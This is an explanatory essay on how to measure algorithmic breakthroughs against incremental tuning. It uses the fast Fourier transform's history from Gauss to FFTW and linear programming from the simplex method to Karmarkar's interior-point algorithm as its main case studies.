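# Breakthroughs and incremental tuning in the history of algorithms

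## What counts as a jump, and how its size is measured

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving any instance of a problem, such as sorting a list of names or multiplying two large numbers. Algorithms for the same problem get faster in two ways. Occasionally, someone finds a new method that greatly reduces the work. Between these breakthroughs, incremental tuning improves existing methods through small refinements, such as better data structures, parameters, heuristics and code.

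How much of the total gain comes from breakthroughs and how much from tuning depends a good deal on what one measures. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, studied chess programs, integer factoring and four other areas, and found that improvements were mostly incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve on the scale of years. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, traced 113 families of algorithms (a family being all the algorithms that solve one problem) and described nearly the opposite pattern, with large but infrequent improvements. Both descriptions can be right because Grace looked mainly at how well programs performed, while Sherry and Thompson looked at how many operations the best known method needs on paper, a measure that leaves out most tuning by design.

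### Operations, constants and crossover

Sherry and Thompson illustrate how to count an algorithm's steps on paper using a directory of n file names. Alphabetizing the names might take 0.5(n² + n) operations, or 500,500 for 1,000 names. Computer scientists shorten this to O(n²), dropping the n term because it is much smaller than n² when n is large, and the 0.5 because it doesn't change with n. O(n²) means that doubling the list roughly quadruples the work. This is the method's asymptotic complexity, which describes how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, ignoring constant factors.

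The size of an improvement in asymptotic complexity depends on the size of the problem, so any measurement of it needs to specify a problem size. Going from O(n) to O(log n) saves a factor of 2 when n is 4, and a factor of 4 when n is 16. For nearest-neighbor search, which finds the stored point closest to a given one, Sherry and Thompson calculate a total improvement of 15× at an input size of 100 and about 4 million× at 100 million.

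The constant factor is the multiplier that O notation leaves out, and most tuning tries to reduce it. It can be very large. In the MIT lecture *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, Leiserson (2018) multiplied two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices (square tables of numbers) by the textbook method, whose work grows as n³. A plain Python program took 21,042 seconds, almost six hours. After nine rounds of changes, the job took 0.39 seconds on the same machine, 53,292 times faster, and the work still grew as n³. Leiserson warns students that gains of this size are unusual, and starting from slow, interpreted Python made this one larger.

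The most famous breakthrough in matrix multiplication came in 1969, when the mathematician Volker Strassen published a way to multiply a pair of 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications. The textbook method is simpler but needs eight, as Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) explains. Splitting a 4,096-row matrix in half twelve times, and saving one multiplication in eight at each level, leaves (7/8)¹², or about a fifth, of the original multiplications. At this size, Strassen's method is at most five times faster, not counting the extra additions it requires.

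Sherry and Thompson checked whether ignoring constants had distorted their results. They rebuilt step counts from published pseudocode for the first and last algorithms in 65% of their families, and found nearly the same improvement with constants as without. Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, rely on that check to justify leaving constants out of a survey of 118 problems. The check is reasonable for steps counted on paper, but it has little bearing on how long a real machine takes per step or how many steps the machine performs at once, the two factors that account for all of Leiserson's gain.

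A method with a better growth rate can still be slower on small inputs because of constant factors. The crossover size is the problem size above which the new algorithm is faster than the old one. GMP, a software library for arithmetic on very large integers, stores these sizes as explicit thresholds. For numbers that are N machine words long, schoolbook multiplication takes O(N²) time, while Karatsuba's method takes O(N^1.585) because it replaces four half-size multiplications with three. GMP's *Karatsuba Multiplication* puts the crossover as low as 10 words, which is under 200 decimal digits on a 64-bit machine. GMP's *Multiplication* lists seven algorithms, which the library uses in turn as the numbers grow. The advantage shifts gradually around each threshold. Toom-3, which follows Karatsuba, has a lower exponent of 1.465, but GMP's *Toom 3-Way Multiplication* describes a range of sizes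 where the two methods take nearly the same time, so successive runs of the tuning program can put the threshold in different places.

At the crossover size, a new algorithm only matches the old one in speed, and its advantage grows as problems get larger. On growth rates alone, Karatsuba multiplication is about 18 times faster than the schoolbook method at a thousand times the crossover size. A theoretical breakthrough can therefore enter practice without a visible jump in speed if the problems people are solving at the time are close to the crossover size.

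Tuning an established method also moves the crossover, and can delay the time when a better method becomes worth using. An older edition of GMP's *Karatsuba Multiplication* models the schoolbook time as aN² + bN + c, and Karatsuba's as three such multiplications at half the size, plus dN + e. The leading term of the second expression is ¾aN², so reducing a, the time each word-by-word product takes, speeds up the schoolbook method more than Karatsuba's and raises the crossover. (That edition's prose has the direction reversed, but its formulas show that the crossover rises.)

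### Old and new software on one machine

Computers became much faster over the same period, so a program that runs faster on a newer computer is poor evidence of a better algorithm. Hardware-adjusted progress is the improvement that remains when old and new software run on the same machine. Grace often had to estimate it by subtracting hardware's approximate contribution from overall progress. A direct test is better when the old programs still run.

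In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) tested old and new programs for Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the formula is true. They ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer. Each solver had 200 problems and up to 900 seconds per problem. On the old computer, the best old solver finished 73 problems and the best new one finished 106. On the new computer, the best old solver finished 93 and the best new one finished 195.

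So hardware-adjusted progress was 33 extra problems on one machine and 102 on the other. The second figure might have been higher, since 195 is close to the maximum of 200. Fichte and colleagues concede that nobody can separate hardware and algorithms entirely, because programmers write for the features of the machines they have. In Leiserson's lecture, for example, one of the nine changes gained a factor of almost 18 by spreading the work over the machine's 18 processor cores, and it would have gained nothing on a single-core computer.

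### Three places where a jump can appear

A new algorithm may need fewer operations than the old one, speed up real programs on real problems, or replace the old one in general use. Any of these can happen without the others.

Strassen's method was clearly a jump in the count of operations, but its practical record is more modest. A contributor to a programming forum, in the thread *Asymptotically faster matrix-multiplication algorithms*, writes that people with large dense matrices sometimes apply a step or two of Strassen before switching to a conventional routine, which can save time. The same contributor doubts that any commonly used version of BLAS, the standard set of linear-algebra routines, ever included the method, because it needs extra storage, is less effective on tall or wide matrices, and has weaker guarantees against accumulated rounding error. This is one practitioner's impression,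 not a survey of libraries, though the reasons are concrete. The 1990 Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm and its successors are a more extreme case. Their constants are so large that Sherry and Thompson know of no implementations.

The reverse also happens. Leiserson's program became tens of thousands of times faster with no change in the exponent.

Other technologies have the same ambiguity. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of artificial intelligence, looked for abrupt progress across the history of technology. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists several things one could measure about the cotton gin, the machine that removes seeds from cotton. These include how much cotton could be ginned per minute under perfect laboratory conditions, how much users ginned per day, and how common gins were. A new gin might transform the first measure years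 before it affected the last, or might never affect the last.

### Years of earlier progress

Whichever of these we measure, we need a rule for calling a step a jump. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what one would expect from extrapolation, and measures its size by how many years early the progress arrived. Below, "jump" and "discontinuity" mean the same thing.

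AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by working out how many years the gain since the last data point would have taken at the previous rate of progress, then subtracting the years that actually passed. In its example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, and a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units is 100 years of progress at the old rate but took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of ten to a hundred years moderate and one of a hundred years or more large, so this one is moderate, just short of large.

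Now suppose that the earlier trend was growth of 20% a year. The step from 600 to 800 is a factor of 1.33, and ln(1.33)/ln(1.2) is about 1.6, so the step equals about 1.6 years of progress at that rate. It took five years, by which time the trend would have reached almost 1,500 units. The development that looked like a leap of nearly a century therefore fell well short of the trend.

Most of the difference here comes from the assumed rate, and little from the shape of the curve. An exponential trend with the same starting slope (two units on a base of 600, or a third of one percent a year) would make the step worth about 86 years. Good annual data would also quickly distinguish the linear trend from the 20% trend, since the linear trend implies 598 units in the year before the 600 and the 20% trend implies 500. Trends are harder to distinguish when data are sparse. AI Impacts generally fits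 either a straight line or an exponential, with a researcher judging the fit, and leans toward the exponential in ambiguous cases. The choice of curve can determine the result. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. AI Impacts therefore reserves the word "robust" for discontinuities that a researcher judged to be a clear departure from an established trend.

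For algorithms, the natural trend is usually exponential, because speed-ups multiply. A 100× breakthrough then equals about 25 years of progress in a field that had been improving by 20% a year, but under seven years in a field that had been doubling its speed annually. Only the first would count as a jump, although both save the same proportion of work. Years of progress is therefore a suitable measure of surprise but a bad guide to credit, because a breakthrough can supply most of a field's total gain and still land close to the trend.

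### Dividing the credit

Suppose a breakthrough makes a program 100 times faster, and twenty refinements then each make it 1.2 times faster. Together, the refinements speed it up by a factor of 1.2²⁰, or about 38, so the total speedup is about 3,800×.

Seconds saved are no use for dividing credit between a breakthrough and tuning, because whichever comes first gets nearly all of it. A run that took 3,834 seconds at the start takes 38 after the breakthrough and one after the tuning, so the breakthrough seems to have saved 99% of the time. If the tuning comes first, it cuts the run from 3,834 seconds to 100 and seems to have saved 97%.

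Logarithms remove the problem because they turn multiplied factors into sums. The log share of an improvement is the logarithm of its factor divided by the logarithm of the total factor. For the breakthrough, this is ln(100)/ln(3,834), or 4.61/8.25, about 56%. The twenty refinements account for the other 44%, regardless of the order in which the improvements came. AI Impacts similarly reports the share of logarithmic progress that came from jumps, alongside their share of the plain total.

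Leiserson's nine changes illustrate a history of pure tuning on this measure. The speed-ups below are Leiserson's, and the log shares are calculated from them.

| Change to the program | Speed-up | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| Python to Java | 8.81× | 20% |
| Java to C | 2.07× | 7% |
| Reordering the loops | 6.50× | 17% |
| Compiler optimization flags | 3.25× | 11% |
| Running loops in parallel on 18 cores | 17.97× | 27% |
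| Working in blocks that fit the fast cache memory | 1.70× | 5% |
| Parallel divide-and-conquer | 1.38× | 3% |
| Vector instructions chosen by the compiler | 1.87× | 6% |
| Vector instructions and other optimizations by hand | 1.76× | 5% |

No single change accounts for much more than a quarter, although the total exceeds 50,000×.

Log share assumes that each improvement has one factor, but a scale-dependent gain (one that changes with the size of the problem) has many, so the correct log share depends on the user's input size. If the nearest-neighbor improvements had come with the same twenty refinements of 1.2×, the new methods would have a log share of 43% at an input size of 100, where they gave 15×, and 81% at 100 million.

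### How a jump appears or disappears in the data

Problem size distorts these measurements the most, as that last example suggests. Li and colleagues, who surveyed the gains from accepting approximate answers, found that improvements that depend on scale tend to be either negligible or enormous, with few in the middle. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, point out that people without enough computing power for large inputs may sensibly choose the method that scales worse, and they think it plausible that this matters in machine learning. As computers improve and people take on larger problems, the other method becomes the better choice, so an apparent burst of invention may be an old idea that people can now run on large enough inputs to benefit from it.

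The measured size of a jump also depends on the spacing of data points. In a field that grows by 20% a year, a tenfold step equals 12.6 years of progress. If the previous data point is one year old, the discontinuity is 11.6 years, which passes the ten-year mark. If the previous point is ten years old and nothing improved in between, the same invention scores only 2.6 years and does not qualify. Gaps can also produce false jumps. When sources give only a range of years for an advance, AI Impacts uses the latest possible year, so several small advances between 2010 and 2015 may all be dated to 2015. AI Impacts does not score a point with fewer than two predecessors, because there is no earlier trend to compare it with, so the first good algorithm for a problem can never qualify.

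The size of a jump also depends on the metric. Grace observes that progress that is slowing by one measure is always accelerating by some other. Each time a chess program's speed doubles, the number of positions it examines doubles too, while its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, rises by the same amount. Measuring memory instead of time also changes the result. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (2025) reports no asymptotic improvement in memory use since the original algorithm in nearly 80% of families.

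Nobody has a usable formula for the complexity of neural networks, so researchers measure how much less training computation a newer method needs to reach the same performance. For a single innovation, this saving is called a compute-equivalent gain. Researchers have to choose the level of performance, and Erdil and Besiroglu show that the estimated pace of progress in image recognition can vary about tenfold depending on whether that level is easy or hard to reach. The essay *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* gives an example of a sharp break that appears in one metric but not another. Language models' prediction error fell fairly steadily over the years, while the length of text they could take in grew slowly until about 2022, then rose sharply after the appearance of FlashAttention, a faster way of computing one of their core operations.

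The same essay notes that the size of a gain can also depend on the direction of comparison. It can be measured by how much more computation the methods of 2020 would need to match those of 2024, or by how much less the methods of 2024 would need to match those of 2020. People often treat the two as one number, but they will differ if the gain depends on scale, perhaps by a lot over a decade. The essay's author knows of little reliable experimental evidence on the size of the gap.

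## The fast Fourier transform, from Gauss in 1805 to the tuned libraries

The fast Fourier transform (FFT) is an especially clear example of a gain that grows with scale. It saves less than half of the work for a dozen data points, but for a million it cuts the work to about 1/50,000. Mathematicians and statisticians found its central trick several times between 1805 and 1965, but only the last discovery changed how people calculate.

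### What the transform computes

A discrete Fourier transform takes N equally spaced measurements, such as air pressure at a microphone, and works out how much of each of N frequencies they contain. Engineers use it to find regular cycles in noisy records and to filter sound. If the measurements are x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, the result for frequency number k is

Xₖ = x₀ + x₁wᵏ + x₂w²ᵏ + x₃w³ᵏ + …, with N terms in all.

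Here w is the complex number e^(−2πi/N). Its successive powers are evenly spaced around a circle, and the Nth power returns to 1. Because each Xₖ is a complex number, it can record both a wave's strength and its timing.

Cooley and Tukey's *An Algorithm for the Machine Calculation of Complex Fourier Series*, published in April 1965, made the fast method famous. It counts a complex multiplication followed by a complex addition as one operation. The direct method takes N² operations because there are N results with N terms each.

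The fast method needs N to be a product, N = ab. Write the position of each measurement as bp + q, where p runs from 0 to a − 1 and q from 0 to b − 1. Write each frequency number k as r + as, where r runs from 0 to a − 1 and s from 0 to b − 1. The power of w that multiplies a measurement is then

(bp + q)(r + as) = bpr + abps + qk.

The middle term has no effect, because w^(ab) = w^N = 1. The remaining work splits into two rounds. The first round multiplies measurements by w^(bpr) and adds them up over p. These subtotals depend on q and r but not on s, so there are only N of them, each with a terms. The second round multiplies the subtotals by w^(qk) and adds them up over q, which gives N results with b terms each. The two rounds take N(a + b) operations in total. For 12 measurements, with a = 3 and b = 4, that is 84 instead of 144.

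Each round consists of shorter Fourier transforms, apart from some extra multipliers called twiddle factors, so those transforms can be split in the same way. If N is a power of two, the splitting can continue down to pairs, which gives log₂ N rounds. Each round produces N new numbers by adding a multiple of one old number to another, so the total is about N log₂ N operations. Cooley and Tukey give the bound as 2N log₂ N because they count an operation for both terms of each pair, although one term needs no multiplication. On their count, the gains below for powers of two are half as large.

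Four measurements are enough to see it work. Let them be 6, 3, 2 and 1, for which w is −i. The first round combines the first with the third and the second with the fourth:

- 6 + 2 = 8 and 6 − 2 = 4
- 3 + 1 = 4 and 3 − 1 = 2

The second round combines those results:

- X₀ = 8 + 4 = 12
- X₁ = 4 − 2i
- X₂ = 8 − 4 = 4
- X₃ = 4 + 2i

The direct formula gives the same answers (for example, X₁ is 6 − 3i − 2 + i), but it has 16 terms, while the two rounds take eight operations. The saving comes from using each first-round number twice. Eight measurements would need two transforms like this one and a third round of eight operations, for a total of 24 operations instead of 64.

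The advantage over the direct method grows almost in proportion to N:

| Measurements | Direct method | Fast method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 144 | 84 | 1.7× |
| 64 | 4,096 | 384 | 11× |
| 1,024 | 1.05 million | 10,240 | 102× |
| 8,192 | 67 million | 106,496 | 630× |
| 1,048,576 (2²⁰) | 1.1 trillion | 21 million | 52,000× |

### A century and a half of rediscovery

Carl Friedrich Gauss had devised the method by 1805. He wanted to interpolate the orbits of asteroids from equally spaced observations, and *The FFT* (2000) suggests that he was motivated by the prospect of so much hand calculation. His example had 12 observations, for which splitting the calculation saves 60 of 144 operations. His treatise, written in Latin, appeared only in 1866, after his death.

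Later human calculators saved work in a different way. Sines and cosines repeat the same values with changes of sign, so a person can add or subtract measurements first and multiply afterward. The German mathematician Carl Runge described this in 1903 and 1905. Cooley, Lewis and Welch (1969), in *The Fast Fourier Transform and Its Applications*, found that the older papers mainly taught savings of this kind, by factors of 4, 8 or more. These factors are constant, so the work still grows as N². But for fewer than about 44 points, an eightfold saving is larger than the saving from repeated halving, and it is much larger than Gauss's 1.7×. The two methods can be combined, though someone who already used the symmetries had little reason to look for repeated halving.

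The splitting trick did appear occasionally. In *The Re-Discovery of the Fast Fourier Transform Algorithm*, Cooley (1987) found it in a 1924 textbook by Runge and Hermann König, which gives it little prominence, and in a few places in a 1930s book of recipes by Karl Stumpff. In 1948, L. H. Thomas needed a large Fourier calculation for IBM punched-card machines, found Stumpff's book in the library and generalized its method. Thomas had been Cooley's thesis adviser, but Cooley learned of this work only after writing his FFT program.

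The clearest of the early versions is a 1942 paper by G. C. Danielson and Cornelius Lanczos, who promised to "double the number of ordinates [measurements] with only slightly more than double the labor". They gave the time for a hand calculation as 10 minutes for 8 coefficients, 25 for 16, 60 for 32 and 140 for 64. Each figure after the first is twice the one before, plus 5, 10 and 20 minutes respectively, which is the pattern expected from doing two half-length transforms and then combining them. The fit is so close that they may have calculated some of the times rather than measured them.

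If the work had grown as N² from the same 10 minutes, 64 coefficients would have taken 640 minutes, about 4.6 times as long as with doubling. If the timings followed the same pattern up to 1,024 coefficients, the work would take 59 hours, compared with 2,700 hours under N² growth. That is 46 times faster, but 59 hours at a desk calculator is more than a week's work, so the method was most useful at sizes few people would attempt by hand. Danielson and Lanczos remarked only that one could apply the reduction "twice or three times" if desired, and they valued it partly as a check on errors.

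I. J. Good came closer still in 1958. His method splits N into factors that have no common divisor, so it can't use 2 repeatedly, and some of the factors have to be fairly large. Even so, a transform of length 8,190 takes only 36N operations, because it splits into 2, 5, 7, 9 and 13, which add up to 36. Cooley and Tukey's formula gives 26N for a length of 8,192. Seven years before their paper, a published method could already reduce the number of operations at this size by a factor of more than 200.

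The splitting trick is a good example of a latent idea, a method that was known, or nearly known, before machines or problems were large enough to make it useful. Interior-point methods for linear programming later had a similar history.

Cooley explains the neglect in much the same way. People overlooked the early forms of the algorithm because the growth in the number of operations didn't matter for small N. He put the point more strongly to Daniel Rockmore, telling him that before 1965 very few people had considered data sets large enough for an asymptotic analysis to seem useful. Cook quotes Rockmore on this in *The Fast Fourier Transform (FFT) and big data*.

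Poor communication is a competing explanation. Danielson and Lanczos published in the *Journal of the Franklin Institute*, which few numerical analysts read. Philip Rudnick, an oceanographic researcher in California, found their paper, programmed the method for his own data, and saw no need to tell anyone until Cooley and Tukey's paper came out. But poor communication can't explain why Lanczos gave the method only a few words and a footnote in his 1956 textbook. Small problem sizes seem to better explain the neglect during the years of hand calculation. Communication probably mattered more in the last decade or so before Cooley and Tukey's paper, when electronic computers could have handled thousands of points. Cooley concedes that people missed the method even where it would have been very useful.

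### The program of 1963 to 1965

By the early 1960s, analog-to-digital converters could sample a voltage several hundred thousand times per second, so long records became common. John Tukey, a statistician, showed the splitting trick to Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, at a meeting of President Kennedy's science advisers. Garwin saw that it could help detect Soviet nuclear tests from seismograph records. In late 1963 he brought his notes to Cooley, a newly hired IBM mathematician, and told him that the problem concerned a crystal of helium-3. Cooley didn't see the significance, put his own research first, and wrote the program after Garwin phoned him repeatedly.

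The algorithm was published partly for legal reasons. A patent attorney at one of Cooley's seminars raised the possibility of a patent, but IBM staff decided to put the algorithm in the public domain instead. This probably helped it spread, as did Garwin's personal contacts, IBM's full-page magazine advertisements and two workshops that each drew about a hundred people from fields as different as heart surgery and oceanography.

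Cooley and Tukey timed their program on an IBM 7094 mainframe, where a transform of 8,192 points took about eight seconds. They give no time for the direct method. If each operation took as long in either method, the direct calculation would have needed between 40 and 80 minutes, depending on which of the two operation counts one uses. Lee Alsop, a geophysicist at IBM, compared the methods on 2,048 samples from a seismograph record of an Alaskan earthquake. Cooley recalls that Alsop got the predicted speed-up, which would be between 90× and 190× at that length, but gives no running times. Alsop also found the fast method more accurate, because fewer operations produce fewer rounding errors.

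These ratios compare the FFT with a calculation that many people avoided. Before 1965, a popular way to estimate the strength of each frequency in a signal was the Blackman–Tukey method, which Tukey had designed partly to avoid computing a large Fourier transform. The FFT's saving in computer time over such workarounds was smaller than 630×, but it also made new work possible. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already had digital methods for processing speech, music and images, and the amount of computing required had been the main obstacle to using them.

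Some users immediately needed more than the published algorithm. The French astronomer Janine Connes had records of about 512,000 points each, for which Cooley puts the speedup over the direct method at about 12,800×, but a record was too long for the fast memory of any existing machine. Her data were also real numbers with a mirror symmetry, so a standard complex transform did four times the necessary work. Cooley and others worked out versions for real and symmetric data, and she and Norman Brenner, a graduate student, wrote a program that kept most of the data in slower storage with little loss of speed.

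### Fewer operations, then faster ones

For many years after 1965, researchers mainly tried to reduce the amount of arithmetic, usually counted as additions and multiplications of real numbers. The original method takes about 5N log₂ N of these operations, according to Johnson and Frigo's *Implementing FFTs in Practice* (2008). The split-radix variant, which mixes splitting by 2 with splitting by 4, lowered the count to about 4N log₂ N and held the record for decades. In 2007, Johnson and Frigo published one of the methods that reduced it to (34/9)N log₂ N, or about 3.8N log₂ N. More than forty years of work had removed about a quarter of the arithmetic. Nobody has proved in general that an algorithm must take N log N steps, so another large reduction remains possible.

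Some of this effort lost its value when hardware changed. Shmuel Winograd found a way to make the number of multiplications grow only in proportion to N, but it required many more additions. That trade was attractive when multiplication was slow. Current processors have special circuits for multiplication, and Johnson and Frigo judge it no longer worthwhile.

Running time improved far more than the operation count. Johnson and Frigo compared FFTW, their free library of transform programs, with a short program from the textbook *Numerical Recipes in C*. On the same 3 GHz Intel processor, FFTW was 5 to 40 times faster, with larger ratios at larger N. This is close to the largest gap one could expect, because they were comparing their own library with code meant for teaching. But FFTW is also competitive with programs that processor manufacturers tune for their own chips. Part of its lead over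 the textbook program comes from vector instructions, which do several arithmetic operations at once. With those switched off, FFTW did roughly as much arithmetic as the textbook program and was still faster.

Much of the remaining difference comes from memory access. A processor reads numbers quickly from its cache, a small store close to the arithmetic circuits, and slowly from main memory. The textbook program finishes each round before starting the next, so a million points take 20 passes over the data. If the data don't fit in the cache, every pass has to fetch them all from main memory.

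Suppose the cache holds 32,768 points. A program can split the million-point transform into pieces of about that size and finish each one while it is in the cache, which reduces the 20 passes to about two. But the programmer has to know the size of the cache, and real machines have several caches of different sizes. Alternatively, the program can finish one half of the transform before starting the other, and treat each half in the same way. After five halvings the pieces fit in the cache, even if the programmer does not know its size, and the whole calculation takes the equivalent of about six passes. Both approaches do essentially the same arithmetic as the textbook program.

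FFTW combines these ideas. A special-purpose compiler generates its basic building blocks, called codelets, which often handle 32 points at a time, while older programs handled two or four. The library selects how to combine them when it runs, so the same source code adapts to different machines. *Notes on the FFT*, an overview from Rice University, ranked FFTW as the fastest program at the time for most lengths on most computers.

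### How the credit divides

The splitting trick accounts for nearly all of the reduction in operation counts. At 8,192 points it cuts the count by a factor of 630, and all later work cuts it by a further factor of 1.32, so the trick accounts for 96% of the total reduction on a log scale. At 2²⁰ points it accounts for 97%.

Tuning accounts for a larger share of the improvement in running time. If it contributed 5×, the low end of Johnson and Frigo's range, the splitting trick's log share is 80% at 8,192 points. If it contributed 40×, the share is 64%. At 2²⁰ points, the shares are 87% and 75%, and 75% is probably more accurate because FFTW's advantage grows with N. These shares use operation counts to estimate the time saved by going from N² to N log N. This somewhat overstates the FFT's advantage, since the direct method reads its data in a simple order that suits a cache. A good programmer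 could also speed up the direct method with vector instructions, so not all of the gain from tuning is specific to the FFT.

The tuning factor also depends on the hardware, as it did for the logic solvers that Fichte and colleagues ran on old and new machines. FFTW's lead widens beyond about 500,000 points because the textbook program slows down sharply when its data no longer fit in the cache. Most of these refinements would have gained little on a machine like the IBM 7094, which had no cache or vector instructions. Much of the later tuning therefore adapted the algorithm to new computers rather than finding gains that programmers had missed in 1965.

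At Gauss's 12 points, however, splitting gives only a 1.7× gain, while the symmetries of sines and cosines give perhaps 4× to 8×. Splitting, which was the later breakthrough, therefore accounts for only 21% to 28% of the combined gain on a log scale.

Whether 1965 counts as a jump depends on whether one looks at theory or practical calculation. The theoretical step came earlier, in Gauss's notes, or in 1942 or 1958 if it has to be in a journal. In practical calculation, 1965 was a jump by any reasonable standard. The earlier record is too sparse to score the jump in years under AI Impacts' rules. On the generous guess that symmetry improved Fourier calculations eightfold between Runge's first paper and 1965, a 630× gain would equal about 190 years of progress at that rate.

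The delay made the jump larger, because most users first met the doubling method when their problems were already large and got the whole gain in one step. Had people used it routinely from 1942, the gain could have built up over two decades, from a factor of about 5 at 64 points to 100 at 1,024 points as computers arrived, and to 630 only when they had records of 8,192 points to analyze. Rudnick and at least two others were already using forms of the method, or working them out for themselves, at about the time Cooley wrote his program, so the idea would probably have spread within a few years anyway.

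## Linear programming: the simplex method, Karmarkar's algorithm and what followed

The fast Fourier transform almost completely replaced a slower method. In linear programming, the simplex method still had a great deal of room to improve when Karmarkar published his breakthrough algorithm in 1984, and people use both approaches today.

A linear program asks for the cheapest or most profitable set of quantities that meets a list of requirements, where the cost and the requirements are all weighted sums. Oil companies were the main users around 1960, and airlines later used it to assign aircraft and crews. Borndörfer and Grötschel (2012), in *Mathematics of Infrastructure Planning (ADM III)*, illustrate it with a diet of two foods that each cost 1 per unit. If x and y are the amounts, the problem is:

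minimize x + y, with 2x + y ≥ 3 (protein), x + 2y ≥ 3 (carbohydrate), x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

On a graph, each requirement is a straight line with the permitted diets on one side of it. The diets that meet every requirement form a region with corners at (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3). If such a problem has a best solution, at least one lies at a corner, so searching the corners is enough.

### From corner to corner

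George Dantzig's simplex method of 1947 starts at one corner of the feasible region and moves along an edge to a better neighboring corner until no neighbor is better. In the example, where lower values are better, it moves from (3, 0), where the objective is 3, to (1, 1), where it is 2. The objective rises to 3 again at the next corner, (0, 3), so the method stops at (1, 1). Because the region is convex, a corner that is better than its neighbors is better than every other corner.

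Real problems have too many corners to check them all. In 1951, a program on the SEAC computer used the simplex method to solve a problem with 48 equations and 71 variables. Each corner corresponds to a choice of 48 variables that may differ from zero, and there are about 10¹⁸ such choices. The method needed 73 steps, though they took 18 hours, according to Bixby (2022) in *Linear Programming*.

In 1972, Victor Klee and George Minty showed that the method can also do extremely badly. A cube in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, and one can walk along its edges and visit every corner exactly once. As *Computational efficiency of the simplex method* (2007) explains, the idea is to find a region with such a path on which every move improves the result. A version with three variables, none of them negative, is:

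maximize 4x + 2y + z, with x ≤ 5, 4x + y ≤ 25 and 8x + 4y + z ≤ 125.

Dantzig's rule increases the variable with the largest gain per unit. It starts with x, which adds 4 per unit but can only rise to 5. The total then goes from 0 through 20, 30, 50, 75, 95 and 105 to 125, as the method visits all eight corners. Increasing z first would have reached 125 in one step. On the 50-variable version of this problem, the rule takes 2⁵⁰ − 1 steps, or about 36 years at a million steps per second.

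The trap depends on the choice of units. If z were measured in hundreds, its gain per unit would be 100 and the rule would pick it first. But mathematicians have built similar traps for several other rules. Borndörfer and Grötschel list as an open question whether any version of the simplex method always runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Practical problems rarely resemble these constructions. From 1977 on, Karl Heinz Borgwardt proved that some versions take polynomial time on average under certain conditions.

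### A polynomial method that nobody used

Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that linear programs can always be solved in polynomial time. He used the ellipsoid method, which other Soviet mathematicians had developed during the 1970s. It starts with an ellipsoid, or stretched ball, large enough to contain the solution, and tests the center. If the center breaks a requirement, the solution must lie in one half of the ellipsoid. The method then draws the smallest ellipsoid around that half and tests its center.

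The ellipsoid shrinks at a guaranteed but very slow rate. With 1,000 variables, each step reduces its volume by about 0.05%. Narrowing it tenfold in every direction takes about 4.6 million steps, and each step updates a table of a million numbers. The rate is nearly the same on easy problems as on hard ones, so the method can't benefit from whatever makes practical problems easy for simplex.

Khachiyan's algorithm improved the bound for linear programming from exponential to polynomial, which was a major advance in theory but had almost no effect on running times. Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, writes that people quickly abandoned it as a practical method, and Borndörfer and Grötschel call it a "total failure" as a solver. It was much more successful as a tool for proving that other optimization problems have polynomial algorithms.

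### Karmarkar's route through the interior

Narendra Karmarkar, a mathematician at AT&T Bell Laboratories, published a second polynomial method in 1984. His bound was O(n^3.5 L) operations, where n is the number of variables and L is the number of bits needed to write the problem. The ellipsoid method's bound was O(n^6 L), which is larger by a factor of n^2.5, or about 32 million for 1,000 variables. By 1989, James Renegar had lowered the bound to O(n^3 L). Karmarkar's method therefore accounts for 2.5 of the three powers of n removed between Khachiyan's bound and Renegar's, or 83% of the improvement on a log scale. These are worst-case bounds and don't measure typical running times.

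Karmarkar's method moves through the inside of the feasible region instead of along its edges. In outline, it rescales the problem so that the current point is well away from every boundary, takes a long step toward a lower objective value, and repeats.

We start at x = 2, y = 1, which costs 3. This diet has 2 more units of protein and 1 more unit of carbohydrate than required. Four quantities have to stay above zero: x, y and the two surpluses.

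1. Rescale. Measure each quantity relative to its current value, so that all four equal 1 and no boundary is closer than another.
2. Choose a direction. If x changes by u and y by v, the four proportional changes are u/2, v, (2u + v)/2 and u + 2v. Their squares add up to 2.25u² + 5uv + 5.25v², which serves as the squared length of the step. For a given length, the cost falls most when u = −11v, so the method removes 11 units of x for every unit of y that it adds.
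3. Move, but stop before the boundary. The protein surplus would run out first. Going 90% of the way to that point gives x = 1.057 and y = 1.086, which cost 2.14.
4. Rescale around the new point and repeat. A second step brings the cost to 2.02, close to the minimum of 2.

Without rescaling, moving in the steepest direction would reduce x and y equally and soon reach the carbohydrate boundary. Going 90% of the way to that boundary would reduce the cost only to 2.40.

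On a large problem, each step takes a lot of computation, because choosing its direction means solving a large system of equations. But the interior-point method needs few steps. Borndörfer and Grötschel report a model with 4 million variables on which an interior-point program took 40 steps and the primal simplex method, Dantzig's original form, took 2.3 million.

Karmarkar's own rescaling was more elaborate. He used a projective transformation, which is like a change of perspective in a drawing, and measured progress by a formula that combined the cost with the distance from the boundaries. This let him prove that every step makes at least a fixed amount of progress. The Soviet mathematician I. I. Dikin had published essentially the simpler rescaling described above in 1967. Western researchers reinvented it in the mid-1980s while simplifying Karmarkar's method, and learned of Dikin's work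 later.

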